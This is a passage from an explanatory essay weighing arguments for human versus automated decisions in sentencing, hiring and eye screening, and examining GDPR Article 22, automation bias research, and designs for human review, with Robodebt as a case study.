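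Susienka also argues that, whatever the defendant wants, people who have to apply a law to someone in front of them keep asking whether the law is right. A judge who must give a teenager ten years for carrying drugs may conclude that the penalty is cruel and say so, and a jury may refuse to convict. If a machine applied the same law correctly in every case, the sentences would be identical, but nobody would have been in a position to be troubled by them. Susienka worries that citizens would gradually stop feeling responsible for what their society does. This is a prediction, though, and journalists or legislators who studied the machine's sentences might be troubled instead. They would see the pattern more clearly than a single judge does, but they would not have to face the teenager.

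### Role reversal

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that whoever judges should be open to judgment in turn. A juror who convicts a stranger of theft today could be accused of theft next year, so she judges under rules that also bind her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this makes a verdict a form of self-rule, and that it is one of the best reasons for keeping juries. A machine cannot be judged in this way because it cannot go to prison.

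In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this reason would still hold even if machines became better than people in every way that affects results.

The political theorist Sonali Chakravarti writes that this vulnerability leads jurors to imagine themselves in the defendant's place and fear punishing an innocent person. She draws on the historian James Whitman, who traces the "reasonable doubt" standard to medieval Christians who feared passing a judgment they thought belonged to God. Requiring all twelve jurors to agree let them share that burden. She argues that an AI system can report that it is 92% certain, but jurors also have to work out what kind of doubt they have and whether it calls for more discussion or an acquittal.

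In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal is valuable for the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends another way. One such end is presumably to stop deciders from imposing harsh rules they will never have to live under. That protection remains if the people who write the machine's rules must live under them. The machine itself has no personal ties to the parties and gains nothing from a harsh sentence.

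Role reversal is also rather theoretical in many courts. A wealthy judge of sixty, for example, runs almost no risk of a burglary charge. Still, most people would be appalled by a law that exempted judges from prosecution, even if it changed no verdicts, which suggests that they value equal standing for its own sake. But they would object partly to the privilege, and a machine does not benefit from being exempt from prison. The argument is therefore stronger against a privileged class of human judges than against a machine.

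### Being heard

The next argument is that a party has a right to a hearing, which requires somebody who can understand what the party says. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, letting someone speak to it does not give them a real hearing.

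Machines differ in how well they respond to reasons. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research from 2017 in which ungrammatical distracting text cut some reading programs' accuracy from over 75% to 7%. Current language models do much better. In the advocacy tests described earlier, a legal argument could change a model's verdict, which a hearing requires at a minimum. But the order in which the model read the two sides could also change the verdict, and no party can accept that as a response to reasons.

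Feeling heard also has practical effects. Chen and colleagues describe decades of research on procedural justice, or how fair people think a procedure is, regardless of its result. People who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept a decision against them and to recognize the court's authority. Being able to speak makes the procedure seem fairer to them even when it has little influence on the outcome, because it acknowledges them as members of the community. Speaking has this effect only if they believe someone took their words seriously. People also judge a procedure fairer when they receive specific reasons, and losers want reasons more than winners do.

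Chen and colleagues tested whether this carries over to machines. A large sample of Americans read about a consumer's claim for a damaged product, a bail decision or a prison sentence, and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the consumer or defendant had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable.

Participants rated human judges as fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both human and AI judges, so participants saw some value in speaking to a machine. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could be rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". It matters most where people would not otherwise get a hearing. If a human arbitrator would decide a customer's claim from the papers alone, the customer might reasonably prefer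 to explain it to an AI arbitrator. This reason for preferring an AI does not apply to a defendant who already has the right to address a human judge.

The researchers also examined why participants preferred people. An exploratory analysis suggested that it was mostly because they expected human decisions to be more accurate and more thorough. Doubts about whether the judge understood the party, or whether the party had a voice, mattered less. If so, the preference could shrink as evidence of machines' accuracy accumulates. Scottish Legal News quotes Lord Sumption's claim that people will not accept adverse decisions from a machine as readily as from a human being. The experiments support him about the present but give little reason to think this will always be true. (The participants were reading about strangers' cases, and someone facing prison might feel differently.)

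None of this shows that a procedure is fair just because people think it is. A chatbot that thanked every defendant warmly but ignored what they said might still be rated highly. A court could test whether its machine takes defendants' statements into account by changing a relevant fact in a statement and checking whether the decision changes, then changing an irrelevant fact and checking that it does not.

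### Mercy and individual justice

Reuben Binns defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalizing from other cases. Machine-learned systems work by generalizing, so on this view they cannot provide it. Susienka similarly objects to being judged by her postcode or her parents' actions. She also claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. In Meehl's example, someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still have reason to choose the revolver with fewer bullets.

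People also generalize. A judge who thinks a steady job makes reoffending less likely has learned that from other offenders. Individual justice can reasonably require the decider to look for facts that distinguish this person and take them into account. Language models can use facts that a scoring formula leaves out, so if they give those facts the right weight, the argument is much weaker against them than against older tools.

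The argument from mercy is meant to hold for any machine. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, justice is about what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. One way to complete the argument is this:

1. A humane legal system sometimes shows mercy.
2. If a rule entitled an offender to a lighter sentence, the lighter sentence would be justice and not mercy.
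3. A machine can lighten a sentence only by following a rule, or at random.
4. So a machine cannot show mercy.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez conclude that automating mercy is impossible even in principle. Suppose a man deserves a year in prison, but a judge lets him go home because his daughter is dying. If a court programs its machine to release everyone with a dying child, the next such parent can demand release as a right. If the machine instead releases one offender in a hundred at random, release is a matter of luck. The summary of the later lecture says only that automating mercy will be "far harder" than automating justice.

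The third premise was easier to accept when programs consisted of written rules. A language model does not follow a written rule when it responds to the dying daughter. One can still object that the model is only calculating and so nobody forgave the man, though in the original thought experiment he goes home to his daughter either way. That objection does not depend on the machine being bound by a rule.

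Other critics object to mercy itself. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who condemned mercy as "a vice" arising from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who thought it undermined fair dealing with both victims and offenders. Mercy's defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Carol Steiker. Some evidence supports the critics. The war crimes experiment and the harsher treatment of Black offenders in Virginia suggest that a judge who is free to be merciful is also free to play favourites.

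Even if mercy is valuable and only people can show it, a person need not decide every case. Presidents and governors already pardon people whom courts have sentenced. A legal system could similarly let a machine set sentences and give a judge the power to reduce them. But relying on a machine for most sentences might change what people want from a court. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) argues that AI will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice", which relies on standard rules. After decades of uniform sentences, the public might regard every reduction as an error.

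### Who may exercise public power

A prison sentence is an exercise of state power, which citizens usually accept only from people who hold it lawfully. A machine seems to have no authority to send anyone to prison because, unlike a judge, it was neither elected nor appointed.

This argument fails if a legislature authorizes the machine by law. Most citizens never voted for the judges or tax inspectors who make decisions about them either, and accept their authority because the law provides for it. The argument is stronger when a machine acquires power without such a law, for example when a county buys a risk score from a company and judges gradually stop departing from it. The company has then influenced sentences, though no voter or legislator agreed to it.

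In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automation can make public power more legitimate. They draw on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any moment. Sparks and Jayaram think that officials with discretion also dominate citizens to some extent. A police officer who decides what counts as "reasonable suspicion" has this kind of power over the people he might search, even if he uses it well. An automated system has no will of its own, so nobody needs to flatter it or worry about its mood.

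One objection to automated decisions is that a machine merely transmits its owner's will. One reply is that a general rule fixed in advance is still better than case-by-case decisions, because people can learn the rule and plan around it. On this view, automation properly reduces domination only if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. A bank's loan software fails these conditions if it just encodes the bankers' interests.

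A speed camera meets these conditions better than a language model does. People cannot plan their lives around a model whose answer may depend on how a file is worded. The model's developer also settles whatever the law leaves open by choosing how to train it. One company might supply every court in a country, and whoever could retrain its model could change thousands of criminal sentences in an afternoon, which no individual judge can do. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring that it publicly approve every change, but it would have to understand the changes.

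Sparks and Jayaram admit that a society governed by machines would feel uncomfortable in some ways. They suggest that freedom and equality may require good relationships with people in power as well as the absence of bad ones, which is close to what Susienka means by recognition.

### What the human presence costs

The law professor Eugene Volokh would let machines decide cases if they wrote good enough opinions. In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), he proposes a contest in which a program and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, he sees no good reason to reject it because of how it works. Chen and colleagues quote him as asking whether AI judges are "at least as fair as human judges" rather than perfectly fair.

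The machine in the thought experiment would pass his test easily. The test is better than a count of correct verdicts in that it examines reasons as well as results, but its result depends on who is on the panel. In the Polish examination, human experts failed three judgments that another AI model rated highly. A panel reading only the opinion also could not detect that an otherwise excellent opinion rested on a mistaken view of which witness was lying. Even if the panel prefers the program's opinions, a defendant may still lose something when no person condemns him.

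In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, another law professor, considers whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, individual treatment or effects on others could justify such a right. He concludes that none of them supports a general right, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He is mainly a critic of the right to a human decision, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it. He also thinks human judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". His conclusion leaves room for a narrower right, such as one that covers only criminal punishment.

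The most serious objection is that keeping a less accurate human decider harms other people. In the example with unequal error rates, the judge wrongly imprisons an additional 3% of all defendants compared with the machine. If a wrongful prison term lasts two years on average, having a human judge adds an average of about 22 days in prison per defendant. Very few defendants would agree to that in advance. If the machine instead wrongly imprisoned 49 people per 1,000 and the judge 50, the average increase would be less than a day, and many defendants might think a human hearing was worth it.

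Most defendants would get the same result from a person or a machine, but thirty in every thousand would each lose two years because the machine wasn't used. Those thirty would find it hard to accept that the court had shown them respect by giving their cases to a person. Patients whose disease is missed because a hospital insists on human diagnosis are in the same position.

Someone has to establish that the machine is more accurate before asking anybody to give up a human decider for that reason. Researchers can do this for diagnosis, less well for bail, and mostly not at all for the length of a criminal sentence.

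### When the alternative is a long wait

Sometimes the choice is between a machine and nobody. A tenant who is owed a deposit of €900 may have to wait more than a year for a hearing, or may give up because a lawyer would cost more than the deposit. A right to a human decision is worth little to her until someone is available to make it. The New Indian Express' *Riddles automatons in the court* describes supporters of AI in courts who hope that a system that does not tire will make justice easier to access. Its author doubts that anyone can predict or control such systems well enough.

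The access argument requires only that a machine leave people better off than waiting does, even if it is no better than a judge. That is plausible for routine debts, where Estonia's semi-automated system prepares payment orders and, according to The Standard, people still check matters such as jurisdiction. The randomised trial of eye screening in young people with diabetes provides stronger evidence, because most of those whom doctors referred to a specialist were never examined, so insisting that a person look at their retinas would not have helped them.

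Susienka accepts that using a machine may sometimes be better than waiting for a person. She warns that each decision to do so makes it easier to use a machine next time and harder to justify training more people. A government that saves money by leaving courts short of judges could then present the machine as the solution to the delays. Her warning does not help the tenant who is waiting now, but it is a good reason to set an end date for using the machine and to keep publishing how long people would wait for a human decision.

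Delay also affects favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. A defendant in jail awaiting a bail hearing would welcome a machine that could release him tonight, and few of the arguments for a human decider give him reason to object. Those arguments matter much more if the machine can also order him to stay in jail. A court could therefore let software approve releases but allow only a judge to order detention. Victims of people the software wrongly released would still have a complaint, so the court would need to test its release decisions carefully.

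### Eye screening, shortlisting and sentencing

The table shows how strong each argument is for three decisions, assuming the machine is at least as accurate as the person it replaces. The last column shows whether better machines would weaken the argument.

| Argument | Eye screening | Shortlisting | Sentencing | Would better machines weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Partly, if their behaviour became predictable |
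| Dignity | Weak | Weak | Strong | No, unless machines became moral agents |
| Role reversal | None | Weak | Moderate | No |
| Being heard | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Yes, to a large extent |
| Individual justice | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Yes, to a large extent |
| Mercy | None | Weak | Moderate | Disputed |
| Legitimacy | Weak | Weak for private employers | Strong without a law, weaker with one | No, but legislation could |

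In eye screening, a patient wants to know whether her retina is damaged, and the photographs contain nearly all the relevant information. She has no case to argue and does not need mercy. The manufacturer and the clinic can answer for mistakes. If the result is bad, she may very much want a person to tell her that she could lose her sight and help her decide about treatment, but that person does not have to be the one who found the damage. Insisting on a human screener would cause some patients to lose their sight and would benefit the others very little.

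Much of the argument from dignity does not apply to shortlisting, because Susienka bases it on duties that come with an existing role, and an employer has hardly any relationship with 400 strangers who have applied for a job. Reading each application for five minutes would take over 33 hours, so a human recruiter will probably skim most of them anyway. An applicant can reasonably demand relevant criteria and a chance to explain something the software may misread, such as two years spent caring for a parent. Better software might provide both. Dismissal is different because an employer already has duties to someone who has worked there for ten years, and she can fairly expect her manager to make the decision and tell her why.

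All the arguments apply to sentencing to some extent, and the objection that human deciders produce worse outcomes is weakest there because nobody can show that a machine chooses better sentences. The arguments about hearings and individual circumstances may lose force as models improve, but a sentence would still blame someone on behalf of the community. A machine can print a reprimand, but unless it is a moral agent, the blame has to come from the people who use it. A judge therefore has to do more than sign the machine's sentences. If she signed forty in an hour, she would have spent ninety seconds on each defendant, which is hardly enough time to judge anyone.

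## Human review of machine decisions

Most laws on automated decisions require a person either to confirm what the machine recommends or to hear complaints afterwards. This protects people only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces, and many of these laws do not require anyone to check whether she does.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

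The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a firm can buy a score from another company and have its own employee formally make the decision. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

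The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

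Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how banks use the scores. If a bank approved 40% of low-scoring applicants after reading their payslips, the score would probably not count as the decision, though the Court did not set a percentage. Its reasoning could also apply to a company that ranks job applicants, if employers rarely look below the top of the list.

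### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK had the same Article 22 until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith. Organisations may now let a machine alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person, but they must inform her, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she wants it and allow her to contest the decision. The police can withhold these safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if they promptly reconsider the decision with a person meaningfully involved. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

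Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Recruitment rewired*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from over 30 employers who spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its case study, software labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and gave the green applicants a real review.

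The ICO's draft guidance sets a fairly demanding test for human review. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the reviewer must see the case while the result can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. In an example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency is making automated decisions if nobody meaningfully checks the results.

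The test matters because the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. An employer that convinces itself that its managers are meaningfully involved will not offer rejected applicants the right to contest the result. An applicant whom a manager rejected at a glance may therefore have no chance to ask for a proper review.

The EU is considering a smaller change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed rewriting Article 22 as a conditional permission, so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) criticised the move away from a prohibition. An early draft from the member states seemed to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The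 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions no change to Article 22 in its summary of that position, and says talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. Until the two sides agree on a law, the existing Article 22 applies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 does not specify how many errors they have to catch. A separate article requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III,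 including hiring and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but also spoils a share *w* of the results that were right. After the review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

This is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

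With *e* at 5% and *c* at 50%, the machine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects 25 of them. She also sees 950 correct results, so she does more harm than good if she spoils more than about 2.6% of these. The limit becomes stricter as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases, if *c* is 50% | Review helps only if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
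| 20% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05% |

By Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, a person who overrides a formula's yes-or-no decisions improves overall accuracy only if more than half of her changes are right.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some are worse than others, and a court or hospital can make use of the difference. Suppose a reviewer looks only at people whom software would detain, 5% of them wrongly, and her only power is to release them. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, and she spots half of the wrongful detentions, her review does more good than harm as long as she releases fewer than about 26% of the people who should be detained. Review that can only release people can therefore be useful even if the reviewer is rather careless.

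*c* probably falls as the machine improves, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct results in a row is also looking for something rare.

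### Automation bias

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes automation bias as the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. Reviewers may follow the advice because they lack the time, context or skill to assess it, or because they want to limit their own responsibility. A caseworker's mistake is easier to excuse if she followed the software than if she overrode it, which would make the mistake plainly her own.

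In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They showed the radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 82% and 46%.

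In terms of the formula, the most experienced group corrected about 46% of the wrong suggestions and spoiled about 18% of the right ones. Their review would lower the error rate only if more than about 28% of the suggestions were wrong, and few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong so often. For the least experienced group, more than about half of the suggestions would have to be wrong. The figures show that experience reduces automation bias without eliminating it, but they don't show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed, because being one step off on the scale counted as an error.

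Training does not eliminate automation bias. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. A rule that only requires reviewers to be "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, therefore seems unlikely to achieve much by itself.

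Telling reviewers to check more carefully also does little if they have only the information the system used. Data Protection Report (2019), describing earlier ICO advice, recommends giving reviewers information that the system does not use, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output. In hiring, for example, software might count years of experience while a person assesses skills that an application form can't capture.

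### What people and machines achieve together

The broadest evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

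In the same experiments, people with AI also did considerably better than people without it, so the result depends on the comparison. A hospital that wants to help its doctors should compare doctors who have the software with doctors who don't. If it already has the software and is deciding whether a doctor should check it, it should compare the doctor and software together with the software alone. In that case, the doctor may well be making the decisions worse.

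The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Apparently, the people who knew more about birds than the AI did could tell when to ignore it. This is a problem for laws that rely on human review, because institutions most want to automate the decisions that machines make better than people, and reviewers are least likely to improve those decisions.

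Most of these experiments tested older AI with participants who had not used it for long, so they do not rule out better combinations of human and machine. But in the Dane County bail trial, real judges who saw a risk score did no better, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task she is checking. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

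The most worrying explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the software looked less carefully when it was off. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after the introduction, so the doctors may have been busier, and the patients who did not get AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The study is a reason to regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI. Hospitals could also schedule some colonoscopies without it, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand, although those patients would lose any benefit the software brings.

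### Two objections to relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and makes roughly this argument:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. The evidence shows that people mostly cannot do this.
3. A government can nevertheless point to the person in the process as a reason to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend.
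4. So the policies give flawed algorithms legitimacy without making them safe.

He proposes requiring an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then approve or reject the proposal through a democratic process.

*State v. Loomis* fits his third step quite well. The Wisconsin court allowed the COMPAS score, despite its known weaknesses, partly because the judge remained free to disregard it.

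One reply to Green is that without the oversight rule, governments might run the same algorithms with nobody watching. They might, but this does not justify a rule that lets an agency skip the question of whether the algorithm works. Another reply is that people may want a human decider for reasons other than accuracy, but a reviewer who rushes through her cases cannot satisfy those reasons either. The second premise is the most open to challenge, since *c* and *w* vary by task and reviewer, as they did among the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues compared. Green could accept this, because he asks only that the agency show its own reviewers are among the good ones.

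The second objection is that a human reviewer can take the blame for failures she had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

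In 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving and relied on a safety driver to step in. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault, but the company had given her a task that people are known to do badly. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI-drafted prescriptions in an afternoon may be in a similar position if one of them poisons a patient.

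Somebody has to be accountable, and a professional who signs something without reading it deserves some of the blame if she had time to read it. The better remedy is to match blame to control, as Digital Diagnostics does by accepting liability for its eye-screening system. Employers can also protect reviewers who disagree with the software. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, describes the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires human oversight and human review of automated decisions about people such as delivery riders. The directive also forbids platforms to punish staff for doing this work, including when they override the system. Many other oversight rules do not address reviewers' incentive to avoid punishment by agreeing with the software.

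### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. From 2015, it compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records to find welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year, so the system spread that income evenly across the fortnights.

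Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The system averages her annual income of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It then counts A$500 as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits and sends her a debt notice.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the system generally calculated the debt from their average income. The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people.

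A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. But it found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Its recommendations included a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, and independent scrutiny of the rules these systems use.

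An official who phoned the student's employer would have cleared her within minutes, but one told to check only the arithmetic would have found that 13,000 divided by 26 is 500 and approved the debt. She therefore lost protection because nobody investigated, not merely because no person was involved. Green's objection also applies, since the scheme rested on an unlawful rule that no amount of case-by-case review should have made acceptable.

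### Designs for review

A reviewer can **judge the case before seeing the machine's output**. This keeps the output from shaping her first impression, and a record of that impression lets the institution measure how often she later changes her mind and whether she was right to. The method saves no time over working without a machine, so it suits decisions that deserve a person's full attention, such as criminal sentencing and difficult diagnoses. In Loomis's case, a provisional sentence written before the judge saw the COMPAS score would have been far better evidence of the score's influence than his later assurance that it had made no difference.

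The evidence is mixed on whether people are more accurate when they decide before seeing the machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing its suggestion, though they liked these versions least. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working with a language model on written cases. Those who gave their diagnosis first averaged 82%, those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, and those without AI averaged 75%. The two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other or from the model alone, which scored 90%. In both AI groups, the software set out where it and the clinician disagreed, which may have mattered more than the order.

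When there are too many cases for a person to judge them all, the machine can pass on only those where its confidence is low. For example, it might have low confidence in 200 of 1,000 cases, which contain 30 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects half the errors and spoils 4% of the correct results would raise the total to 63 errors by checking everything, but lower it to about 42 by checking only the 200. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a related design, in which a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk score. Selective review suits screening and other large-scale work with a clear right answer. It fails when the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as the pneumonia model would have done for patients with asthma, and it does little for shortlisting unless the employer can define a wrong rejection.

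Corroboration requires evidence from a source other than the machine. It suits accusations such as fraud, misconduct or poor performance, because someone can usually find the relevant facts. California's SB 947 requires a version of it for some dismissals, and corroboration would have stopped most Robodebt claims. A second reviewer's approval does not replace this evidence. Two reviewers who each catch half the errors will together catch three-quarters if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only half if both trust the same machine output. The EU AI Act requires separate confirmation by two people for some uses of facial recognition and similar technology, which will help to the extent that each person checks independently.

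Auditing a random sample is better at finding repeated faults than at protecting any one person. If a flaw affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 250 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them, although the auditor still has to recognise it. A flaw that affects one case in 10,000 will probably not appear. Sampling therefore suits routine decisions whose errors are mild or reversible, such as most shortlisting and, eventually, the kind of low-risk drug renewals Utah is testing. An employer should sample the rejected applicants in particular, since nobody else will look at them. Auditors can measure *c* most directly by planting a few wrong outputs among the real ones, counting how many the regular reviewers catch, and withdrawing the planted outputs before they take effect.

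Letting people appeal to a human reviewer after the decision takes the least staff time, because the reviewer sees only disputed cases. Appeals work well for a refused loan or a blocked payment, where the customer knows about the decision and often has information the software lacked. They work badly for a patient whom software has wrongly declared healthy, because she has no reason to complain, and for a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software was involved. Even when people know, few may appeal. If a system wrongly refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects 8 of those refusals, the other 92 stand.

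Appeals can also correct individual cases without fixing the fault that caused the errors. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals in Australia, ruled several times that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt claim. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher forum, where a public decision might have ended the scheme, and it kept sending debt notices to other people for more than two years. An appeal system needs a rule that when a reviewer finds a fault in the software, the institution must look for other cases with the same fault and correct them.
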